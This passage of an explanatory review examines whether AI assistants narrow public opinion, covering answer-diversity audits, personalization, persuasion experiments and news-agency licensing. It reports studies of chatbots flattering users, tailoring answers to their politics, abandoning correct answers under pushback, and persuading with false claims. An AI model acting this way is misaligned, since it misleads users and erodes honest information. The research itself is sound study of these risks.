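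They found a similar pattern when they asked about poverty and homelessness. The odds of mentioning a universal basic income rose about 27-fold in the large finished models, while the odds of mentioning reforming landlords' practices fell by about 95%. If each idea had appeared in 10% of answers before, a basic income would now appear in 75% and landlord reform in 0.5%.

The study probably exaggerates how much assistants leave out. The requests were for a one-sentence description of the best approach, and a sentence has room for only one or two ideas. A longer answer might have included landlord reform. Finished models also tend to write more concisely than base models, so they can mention fewer topics. The comparison with base models shows how later training changed the mix of ideas. It doesn't show whether the new mix is narrower than what people would otherwise read, because a base model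 is not a record of public debate.

The models also favoured different topics. Most of the finished open models mentioned nuclear power less than their base versions did, but small commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI mentioned it much more. When Peter and colleagues asked these models to brainstorm before answering, they gave a slightly wider range of solutions. A model trained specifically on climate questions stayed closer to the mix of the base models.

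I find this kind of audit more useful than counts of metaphors for studying influence on opinion. The Associated Press's daily list of top stories probably influenced front pages by showing editors what was important, and a user who asks an assistant for the best solution is asking for similar guidance. Different companies' models could give every user the same two or three policies to think about, even if the models described them in different words and took no side.

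### How many different claims models make

Wright and colleagues measured how many different claims assistants make when they answer questions of fact. Their 155 topics included general subjects, such as nuclear weapons and marriage, and people and events from 12 countries. They collected 1.7 million answers from 27 models and extracted 70 million claims. For comparison, they extracted claims in the same way from up to 40 web pages that a Google search returned for each topic.

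The table gives the average effective number of claims per topic. Retrieval means the model received passages from web pages along with the request.

| Source | Effective number of claims |
| --- | --- |
| Average model without retrieval | 940 |
| Average model with retrieval | 1,596 |
| GPT-5, the most diverse model | 2,621 |
| Web search | 3,110 |

Every model was less diverse than the web pages. The pages had 18.7% more effective claims than GPT-5, which means GPT-5 had about 16% fewer than the pages. The University of Copenhagen's press release about the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), mistakenly says that GPT-5 had 18.7% less variety. The true gap is probably larger than either figure, because 40 pages are a small sample of the web and the researchers could not fully correct for that.

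Newer models gave more diverse answers than older ones in every family except Qwen, and the largest gains from one generation to the next came with Google's Gemma 3 and with GPT-5. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the newest model in the study, so today's assistants may have narrowed the gap further. Among open models, small ones had about 220 more effective claims per topic than medium-sized ones, and large ones had about 190 fewer. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorize standard accounts more thoroughly. But GPT-5 was the most diverse model in the study, and it is presumably larger than any of the open models, though OpenAI does not disclose its size.

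This improvement over time seems to conflict with the similarity of about 0.8 that Schaeffer and colleagues found in both older and newer models. Much of the difference comes from how similarity was measured. When Wright and colleagues also scored the answers in their study by cosine similarity, most of the improvement over time disappeared, along with the effects of retrieval and model size. Cosine similarity can miss factual differences. For example, the sentence "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its exact denial have a similarity of 0.94. Counting claims is therefore the better guide to what people could learn from an assistant, and it shows the more encouraging trend.

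Retrieval raised the diversity of answers by about 70% in a study by Wright and colleagues, who deliberately varied which relevant passages a model received. The increase may be smaller in commercial products, and probably would be in an assistant that fetched the same few top pages for everyone.

Retrieval also helped some countries' topics more than others. The researchers ran their searches from the United States, and American topics were among those that gained most. Retrieval helped more when the web pages about a country's topics were more varied. The researchers compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five of eight countries, and did not reflect the local ones more for any. The requests were in English, so the result may not hold for someone who asks in Korean or Portuguese.

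In the press release, Wright says that people are largely exposed to the same information over and over again. The audit supports a more limited conclusion, because it measured what models offer to a whole population. One answer that summarizes several sources could easily contain more claims than the first page of search results, so an individual might learn a wider range of facts from an assistant even while the population learned a narrower one. The same was true of a small-town newspaper that added national wire stories to its local ones. To find out whether this happens with assistants, researchers would need to know what people read.

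### News agencies as suppliers to assistants

The variety of assistants' answers about the news depends partly on the reports they can draw on, and news agencies now supply some of these directly. In 2023 AP licensed part of its text archive to OpenAI, and in January 2025 it agreed to provide a live feed for Google's Gemini app. Reuters agreed in 2024 to let Meta's assistant use its reports to answer news questions. Agence France-Presse made a similar agreement with the French company Mistral in January 2025.

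When a developer trains a model on an archive, millions of other documents dilute the archive's influence on the model's answers. A live feed, however, can supply most of the content of an answer about an earthquake that morning. This arrangement resembles a traditional wire contract, except that there is no local editor.

These contracts could make answers about the news both more accurate and more alike. An assistant that uses the agencies' reporting can rely less on old training data or unreliable websites. But assistants that draw on the same dispatch will share its mistakes, even if their models differ. They would count as one supplier in the levee model.

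Citations can hide this kind of dependence, because three outlets cited by an assistant may all have reprinted the same AP story. An audit of citations would need to compare each cited article with the news agencies' stories, as researchers in the Netherlands did for news websites.

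## Whether different users get different answers

AP sent the same dispatch to Republican and Democratic newspapers, but an AI assistant can give a Republican and a Democrat different answers, because its output depends on the wording and language of the question, what the user tells it and any saved record of earlier conversations. If the answers match what each user already thinks, one supplier could serve a billion users without making their opinions more alike.

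### Two groups with opposite views

Suppose half of a town opposes new levees, rating them 2 on a five-point scale, and half supports them, rating them 4. The spread of opinion is then 1. Everyone asks an assistant and gives its answer half the weight in their new opinion, except in the fifth row of the table.

| What the assistant does | Opponents end at | Supporters end at | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
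| Answers 3 to everyone | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Answers 4 to everyone | 3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Repeats each user's own view | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Goes further than the user (1 or 5) | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Answers 3 with praise, and users give it a weight of 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Answers 3 with praise, and users hear support for a stronger view (1.5 or 4.5) | 1.75 | 4.25 | 1.25 |

Let m be the gap between the answers the two groups hear, divided by the gap between their opinions, and let w be the weight users give the answer. Hearing the answers multiplies the gap between their opinions by 1 − w(1 − m). Opinions converge if m is below 1, even when the assistant partly agrees with everyone, and move apart if m is above 1. In the model by Thejaswi and colleagues, personalization preserves differences in writing style in much the same way.

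An agreeable tone can work in either direction, as the last two rows show. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which users trusted sycophantic chatbots more than others, which would raise w. The research also found that chatbots validated users almost 50% more than other people judging the same situation, so users may also take the tone as support that the rest of the answer doesn't give.

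### How far answers follow the user

In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five early chatbots 333 opinions adapted from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. The chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, with ratios from 1.6 to 6.2. But 199 of the opinions favoured the cause in question and 134 opposed it. A chatbot that always took the favourable side would have agreed 1.5 times as often as it disagreed, so the lowest ratio is weak evidence of sycophancy.

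Later tests keep the question the same and change only the signals about the user. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models about ten contested topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. One version of a question might mention "undocumented migrants" and the other "illegal immigrants", the term AP dropped in 2013. Changing such terms reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of question pairs for open models and 4.2% for closed ones.

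Opposing terms moved the average answer by 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Opposing premises, such as pressure on public services or the economic benefits of immigration, moved it by 1.14, although some of that gap may reflect agreement with the premise. If the two groups in the levee example got answers 0.74 points apart, centred on 3, the spread would fall from 1 to 0.69, or to 0.79 if the answers were 1.14 points apart. Users' own wording would therefore preserve some of their disagreement, but the assistant would still narrow it.

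Stating a political identity has a much larger effect. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party to six models. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of questions. That share rose to 85% to 93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat and fell to 14% to 43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. Each user would therefore get answers closer to their own party's on most questions.

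The models may have treated "as a conservative Republican, I want your view" partly as a request for a conservative answer. Törnberg and Schimmel think this explains only part of the shift. They also found the conservative label moved answers about eight times as far as the progressive one, probably because the answers started on the left and had little room to move further left.

Models that respond strongly to a user's identity do not necessarily adapt to the user's stated opinion. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on policy news and scored the answers from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). Kimi K2.5's answers differed by as much as 15.8 points between users described as right-leaning and left-leaning, but moved 5.2 points against users' stated opinions. Llama 3.3 responded more to opinion, with gaps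 of 4.6 points for identity and 10.3 for opinion. The prompts told each model the background of the user it was writing for, which may have encouraged tailoring.

Most people don't announce their politics before asking a question, so the information stored about them may matter more. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then tested models with and without each student's history. Adding a short profile made from that history increased overly agreeable personal advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models tested, showed no significant change.

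The students also rated how well explanations of political topics reflected their views. Using their two-week history raised the ratings only when a model could work out those views, and then by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. GPT-4.1 Mini worked them out at least somewhat accurately for 71% of students, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. The effect was modest and the sample small, but a regular user's assistant may have stored a longer history.

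### Language, country and chance

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), models read short official summaries of 48 Swiss federal referendums and voted yes or no. GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 94%. Llama 4 Maverick did so on 58% and Mistral Large on 50%. Llama voted yes on 65% of the proposals in German and 94% in Italian.

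These differences showed no sign of following the political divide between German-speaking and French-speaking Switzerland, though with 48 votes the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. So for some models, language makes answers vary between communities, but not necessarily in ways that preserve their existing disagreements. Language can also affect whether people get an answer at all. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of the short German summaries and 54% of the Romansh ones.

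The political lean of chatbots' answers can also depend on the country they are asked about. Before Sweden's 2026 election, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six chatbots on the parties and their issues. Their answers tended towards the position of the largest party, the Social Democrats, while a similar American test found that every model leaned towards the Democrats. The chatbots in the Swedish test generally followed explicit instructions to argue for or against something, so a user could override the default by asking.

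Two people who type the same words can also get different answers by chance. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) cites a 2024 audit of three chatbots on disinformation about the war in Ukraine. Repeating a prompt in a new chat changed the accuracy of the answer for up to 53% of prompts. Such random variation does little to keep two political camps apart, because it is as likely to move an opponent of the levees towards supporters as away from them. If the common answer of 3 varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5, the final spread in the levee example would be 0.56 instead of 0.5.

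### Leans that users share

Answers can vary between users and still favour the same things. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested for a bias towards existing policy in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, published in *Environmental Research Communications*. One pair of prompts concerns a rule that pauses wind turbines while birds are migrating, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. In the first version, a political staffer is considering introducing the rule, and in the second, the rule is already in place and the staffer asks whether to repeal it.

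ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports a test of six chatbots on 24 scenarios, which combined four topics, three user roles and two phrasings. The researchers presented each scenario both as a new plan and as an existing one, and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, which made 4,800 prompts per chatbot. On average the chatbots backed a plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and 34% when it was new.

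The researchers estimated that the odds of support were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The two averages imply a ratio of about 4.5, so the larger figure presumably comes from comparing answers within the same scenario. Only 6.2% of the variation in answers came from differences between chatbots, and two newer models showed the same pattern. Switching to a rival assistant would therefore have made little difference.

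Some preference for existing policy is reasonable, because repeal has drawbacks and a policy's existence suggests that somebody once thought it worthwhile. A gap of 36 percentage points still seems large when the prompts differed only in which option was already in place. The lean was also limited to certain kinds of advice. The researchers found no strong sign of it for recipes or home heating, and they called their evidence on electric cars tentative.

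If assistants lean towards existing policy, they could make opinions more alike within each town while preserving differences between towns. If one town already has a levee tax and another doesn't, an assistant would tend to tell people in the first to keep it and people in the second not to adopt it. University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes something similar for cars. The chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway, where such cars are common, than to users in Canada. In both countries, though, they recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them.

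Evidence from outside climate policy is mixed. Models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the Swiss test, Grok voted no on 94% of proposals and Mistral on 83%, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. The other six models Barmettler analysed split their votes roughly evenly. The Swiss proposals were real, so models may have drawn on what they had learned about each one, whereas the Waterloo prompts gave them little to base an answer on.

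Some shared leans don't fit on a left–right scale. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) asked GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok to divide social budgets for Spain and Germany, and all four departed from the usual European pattern in a similar way. The paper's explanation is that housing and youth unemployment get far more public discussion than pensions and routine health spending, so the amount written about each area is a poor guide to its share of the budget.

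### What political questionnaires miss

Most tests of political stance make a model choose from a fixed list of answers, and most place models left of centre. Barmettler gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss members of parliament had also answered. The models' answers all fell in a narrow region on the centre-left. Leading models from different families agreed with each other more (92.3% on the study's scale) than politicians in the same party did (88.6%).

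A forced choice can turn a slight tendency into a unanimous result. Suppose a model must answer "support" or "oppose" on the levees and gives "support" a probability of 55%. At a temperature of zero, it will answer "support" every time, and a hundred repetitions will make it look like a committed supporter. In an ordinary conversation, the same model might set out the arguments on both sides and recommend neither. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) had models complete unfinished sentences instead of choosing between fixed options, and they mostly produced balanced lists of perspectives. The paper suggests that the left lean in earlier tests may come from the forced-choice format.

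The choice of questions also matters. On the Swiss questionnaire, most leading models agreed most with left-wing parties. On the referendums, most agreed most with centre and centre-right parties, and a model's position on one test did not predict its position on the other. Both tests forced a choice, so the format alone can't explain the difference. Barmettler thinks models may accept progressive principles but reject specific bills once the costs are clear. Only eight models took both tests. They may have memorized some referendum results, although they matched the public's vote about as well on referendums held after their release.

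Models can also infer from a questionnaire who is asking. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe the likely user, 94% of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or academic. Asked which answer that person wanted, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. The left lean still seems to hold for ordinary users, though, because introducing the user as a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American" moved the answers by less than a tenth as much as the conservative label did.

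Free conversation has its own forms of bias, which questionnaires can't detect. In the test by Fu and colleagues, the share of answers that left out one side's facts or arguments rose from 9% to 28% when the user stated an opinion. When the prompt gave only the user's identity, the share was 20%, although the answers still moved clearly towards that identity's politics. A user who had not stated a view might not notice the tailoring. Tests with open answers and several kinds of user are therefore the best guide to what users hear, but they are still uncommon.

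### Facts and values

On matters of fact, the tests best support the view that different users get the same answer, which brings them together around the truth or a shared mistake. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw out agreement. They counted agreement as sycophancy only where the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Adding a matching profile of the user increased sycophancy by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. That is a small increase for messages written to provoke agreement, though the figure for facts alone may differ because the messages also covered moral claims and users' views of themselves.

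Users who push back can get more agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which asking "Are you sure?" made chat models drop a correct answer on 10% to 80% of items, depending on the model and the wording. The range partly reflects how confident each model was in its original answer. A determined user could therefore have kept a false belief with an assistant's help, though the same question also pushes models away from wrong answers.

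On questions of value, the answers people get depend on what the assistant can tell about them. People who reveal nothing get either a balanced account or the same mild lean as everyone else, and both would narrow opinion. People who state their politics get answers much closer to their own side, which would preserve most of the difference between the sides. The evidence doesn't show whether assistants push the sides further apart, because the tests compare a model's answer with its default answer, not with what the user already believed. An answer that moves two points to the right may still be to the left of a very conservative user.

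The balance between these outcomes could shift as assistants store more about their users, or as companies change how they train the assistants. In one set of human ratings that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, raters preferred the more agreeable answer to a mistaken moral or personal claim 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In another set, raters recruited in five countries to capture diverse values preferred the less agreeable answer slightly more often.

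## Experiments on people who consult or write with an assistant

Audits show what assistants tell people, but only experiments can show how those answers affect opinion. Nearly all experiments so far measure how far the average opinion moves, and very few report the spread of opinion, so we have much more evidence about persuasion than about narrowing.

### Writing with suggestions

Email programs and word processors now offer to finish people's sentences. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such suggestions affect what writers think. In the experiment, 1,506 Americans were asked to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or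 that it is bad. These writers could accept the suggested words, ask for new ones or ignore them.

People who wrote with the optimistic assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the pessimistic assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the optimistic assistant's users said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The average answer moved towards the assistant's position by 0.22 standard deviations in the optimistic group and 0.19 in the pessimistic group.

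The posts shifted by about 0.5 standard deviations, more than twice as much as the survey answers. Anyone who judged opinion from AI-assisted writing alone would therefore overestimate how many people had changed their minds.

These are shifts in the average, and their effect on the spread of opinion depends on who uses which assistant. If half the public used each assistant, the two halves would be about 0.4 standard deviations apart, and the overall spread would rise by about 2%, provided the spread within each half stayed the same. If everyone used the optimistic assistant, the spread would narrow only if the assistant moved critics of social media further than enthusiasts. The experiment can't show whether it would, because Jakesch and colleagues asked about people's earlier opinions only after the writing task, and by then the assistant had affected the answers.

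Mor Naaman and a team at Cornell reported two further experiments, with more than 2,500 participants in total, in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The issues included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, and Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* also lists fracking and genetically modified organisms. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions ended up, on average, almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who did not.

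Warnings did not keep people's attitudes from shifting. "We told people before, and after, to be careful", Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. About three quarters of the people who got suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

The suggestions also shifted the opinions of people who accepted none of them. These people made up about 30% of participants, according to Dolan (2026), *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The suggestions shifted opinions more than a static list did, so exposure to arguments is probably not the whole explanation. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people partly infer their opinions from what they have just written. This effect could make a writing assistant more influential than a newspaper that printed the same arguments, but it can't explain the shift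 among people who wrote every word themselves.

In both studies, the researchers deliberately slanted the model. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported the side they had chosen. Ordinary assistants are less slanted, so their effect per essay is presumably smaller.

### Handing over the essay

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a chatbot. The 27 who used it to write a large part of their essay were 68.9% more likely to stay neutral than people with no chatbot. For example, if 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

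People decided for themselves how heavily to use the chatbot, which weakens the comparison. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness may be more willing to let the chatbot write the essay. The 28 people who used the chatbot lightly or not at all wrote essays much like those of the group that had no chatbot.

A second test avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays on self-driving cars written by students in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had three models revise them using the expert feedback the students had received. The models changed the essays much more than the students' own slight revisions had, and in a common direction rather than many different ones, even when asked only to correct the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". A Claude model's grammar edit reversed the comparison, so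 that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the sentence's conclusion that America was not ready.

Some of the evidence for a common direction comes from two-dimensional maps of embeddings, and maps of this kind made metaphors about time look more alike than they were. But simple word counts also show that the models replaced far more of the students' vocabulary than the students themselves did.

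Both tests measure text, not belief. The student presumably still thought the drawbacks were greater, but readers of the edited essay would not know that. They could therefore see a narrower debate even if no writer had changed their mind.

### Conversations meant to persuade

In the largest experiments, people talk with a model instructed to change their minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 British political issues and collected 76,977 responses. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Average agreement moved 8.3 points more than in a control group when the models were simply told to be as persuasive as possible, and 10.6 points more when they were told to supply facts and evidence.

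Conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Giving the model information about the user's views or background added less than half a point on average. A persuasive model therefore doesn't need a different argument for each person, much as a wire service sends everyone the same dispatch. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people had kept 36% to 42% of the original shift in their views. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

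A *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues, also from 2025, tested whether chatbots could change people's views of political candidates. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that participants moved towards their less preferred candidate in the United States, Canada and Poland, the three countries studied. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real campaigns.

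Newer models have been tested against stronger human persuaders and still do better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, without telling participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table gives the average shift in points on the same 0 to 100 scale, relative to a non-political chat.

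| Persuader | Average shift |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produced. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation, so a persuasive source could easily spread the same error to many people.

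When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. For comparison, AP's ban on the term "illegal immigrant" lowered support for border security by 0.8 percentage points per standard deviation of exposure, though that is a change in the share of people rather than in position on a scale.

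These results are also averages, but one bears on the spread of opinion. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who agreed less with the statement beforehand and 3.7 points among those who agreed more. If the AI moved someone at 30 up by 15 points and someone at 70 up by 9, the gap between them would shrink from 40 points to 34. Persuading everyone towards one position could therefore narrow the range of opinion as well as shift it. Some of the difference between the two groups may arise only because people near the top of the scale have less room to move.

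Persuasion can also change how firmly people hold a view. Studies in *Nature* and *Science* examined which side people take, while *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* examined their confidence. GPT-4 talked with 1,968 people and tried either to strengthen or to weaken views they had stated. It made people less confident, for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that it could make them more confident. People who are less sure of their views may be easier to bring into agreement later, but they can lose confidence without their views becoming more alike.

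### Ordinary questions

Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read the summaries that popular chatbots produce when asked about a historical event. The summaries shifted readers' social and political opinions, although nobody had told the chatbots to change anyone's mind. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, calls the shift subtle and reports that the questions were neutral and the facts accurate. The influence must therefore have come from which facts the summaries included and how they described them, much as a sober wire report can favour one side by what it leaves out.

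In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants gave their view before and after reading an AI's response. In 21% of cases they switched to the AI's side, in 29% they became more confident in a view the AI had confirmed, and in 22% nothing changed. In 19% they moved away from the AI's position, but some of them had misread it, and the figure falls to 12% when measured against what they thought the AI had said. Switching brings opponents together, while confirmation can push people who already agree with the AI further from everyone else, so the effect on the spread of views depends on the balance between the two.

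Wrong answers can be as influential as right ones when nobody corrects them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), psychology students talked with assistants that had different records of accuracy. Without feedback, the students' confidence moved towards the assistant's position by 43 to 46 percentage points, whatever its record. On the first question, however, an assistant arguing for the truth was more persuasive than one arguing for a falsehood. When an earlier group of students learned the right answer after each conversation, a bad record made the assistant less persuasive. People who ask about history or public policy rarely get such feedback.

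### Whether people end up closer together

Few randomized studies report how far apart people are after consulting an assistant. The best is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30. These included problems with a right answer, such as working out a tax bill, and choices without one, such as how much money to share with a stranger or whether to support a policy that raises household incomes but causes inflation. People first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes, usually after telling it their leaning.

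The chatbot was sycophantic, making 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Still, the average decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer after a chat than without one. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push the two sides apart.

The gap between two camps can shrink much more than the overall spread of decisions. Suppose two equal camps start one standard deviation apart and the gap falls to 0.78. If the spread within each camp stays the same, the standard deviation of everyone's decisions falls by about 5%. The drop would be larger if the chatbot also made people within each camp more alike, and smaller if it made them more varied.

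In the levee example, opinions converge whenever the answers that two groups hear differ by less than the groups do. This experiment suggests that an ordinary chatbot's answers meet that condition, even though they favour whoever is asking. Conlon and Schwardmann think that people expect some flattery and discount it. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less. When the researchers told the chatbot to be much more supportive, the convergence weakened, but the two sides did not end up significantly further apart than people who had no chat. The researchers also sent the standard opening messages to 102 other models, which were on average about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot.

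Some of the convergence came from reduced error. On questions with a right answer, people who used the chatbot were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. But decisions converged about as much on questions with no right answer, where the narrowing could reflect better information about the choice or deference to the same adviser.

The experiment can't show whether a shared assistant narrows opinion more than other sources would, because its comparison group had no help. A web search or a talk with a friend might have had the same effect. Most of the tasks were also economic decisions that people had never faced, which probably makes advice more influential than it would be on abortion or immigration. Studies that do compare assistants with search tend to measure other outcomes. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their work on expert persuaders, cite one by Luettgau and colleagues, which found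 that conversational AI raised political knowledge as effectively as people's own searches, but equal gains in knowledge don't imply that opinions became equally similar.

### Assistants in group discussions

An assistant can also mediate between people who disagree. The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which helps members of a group reach a consensus. Tessler and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2024 that such AI can help people find common ground in democratic deliberation. Here the aim is to narrow opinion, and the participants have agreed to try.

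In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 1,173 Americans into groups of three to discuss a policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Before the discussion, some participants talked for seven minutes with an AI that asked about their reasoning but offered no opinion. Others wrote down their thoughts alone or watched an unrelated video.

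During the discussion, the gap between a group's two most extreme members shrank by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale in the AI groups, 0.45 in the groups that had written alone and 0.37 in the video groups. Each decrease is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the AI groups converged more than the others. From start to finish, people in all three conditions changed their opinions by about the same amount. The AI seems mainly to have made some of that change happen before the discussion.

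The AI groups' discussions also scored 0.31 standard deviations higher for quality than the video groups' discussions. The language model that had questioned the participants did the scoring, so it may have favoured the kind of reasoning it had encouraged, but Li and colleagues checked its scores against another model's scores and a sample of human judgements.

Other tests suggest that AI can improve how people talk without changing what they think. In *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023), an assistant suggested new wordings for people's messages during a political argument. People were free to refuse the suggestions, and the quality of the conversations still improved. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes a similar experiment over four rounds of group chat. AI suggestions can make people less likely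 to sort themselves by opinion, but only 6.4% of participants changed their stance at any point. If people with different views keep talking, a society can have less conflict without losing variety in belief.

### Small shifts in the same direction

A shift too small to notice in one person can matter when a single source causes it in millions of people. Naaman gives the example of elections, where "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to change a result.

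Suppose a state has 7 million voters, a third of them ask an assistant about the candidates, and the answers change one vote in 200 among those who ask. If all of these roughly 11,700 votes move from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by about 23,300. If those voters had instead used thousands of unrelated sources, each as likely to push one way as the other, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the margin would typically have moved by only about 200. As in the levee model, the difference comes entirely from sharing a source.

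Repetition could matter too. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40% of any shift survives each month. With one conversation a month, that person would eventually remain almost 7 points from where they started, even just before the next conversation. This assumes that every conversation is as effective as the first. Nobody has shown that, and the small effect of eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot in the basic-income experiment is a reason to doubt it.

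### The case for limited effects

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, argue that fears about AI's effect on public opinion are probably exaggerated. They expect that most people will keep consuming little political news and that lasting, large-scale changes in opinion will remain hard to bring about. They think AI is more likely to reinforce people's existing habits than to transform how they understand politics.

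The experiments support much of this. Their effects fade, and the largest ones come from paid participants who had a long conversation on a topic they had not chosen. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose AI beat the debaters, accept that exposure can matter more than skill for mass persuasion, because the number of people a message reaches varies far more than its effect on each of them.

The argument fits campaigns better than it fits questions that users ask for themselves. A campaign has to win the attention of people who would rather do something else, whereas someone who asks an assistant how a new tax works is already paying attention. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 89.5% of the messages users sent on political matters were requests for information, help with writing or help with documents. Topics included courts, taxes, wars and public services. Hardly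 any of this would count as following political news, so a person who avoids the news may still get an account of how a policy works from an assistant.

People also tend to ask about things they are unsure of. In the experiment with psychology students, the assistant was less persuasive when the students had been confident at the start. Assistants should therefore have fairly little effect on party loyalties and long-held moral views, but they may change opinions on an unfamiliar ballot measure. Fading also matters less in such cases, because someone who asks while filling in the ballot will vote before the effect wears off.

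But letting users choose the questions also limits how much an assistant can change public opinion on any one of them. If 5% of people ask about the levees and their average opinion shifts by 2 points, the average for the whole town shifts by only 0.1 points. A wire service could put the levees on every front page in the state on the same morning, while an assistant mostly discusses them only when someone asks. Its influence on a single question would be greatest when an election, an epidemic or a war leads millions of people to ask the same thing in the same week.

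## Writing and opinion since assistants came into wide use

It is rare for millions of people to ask an assistant about the same issue in the same week, so most of its influence would have to build up gradually, through everyday writing and questions. Researchers have looked for such effects in published text, computer code, scientists' choice of topics and chat logs. They have found clear changes in wording and much weaker signs of change in ideas, but very few have measured how widely opinions vary.

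### Writing style

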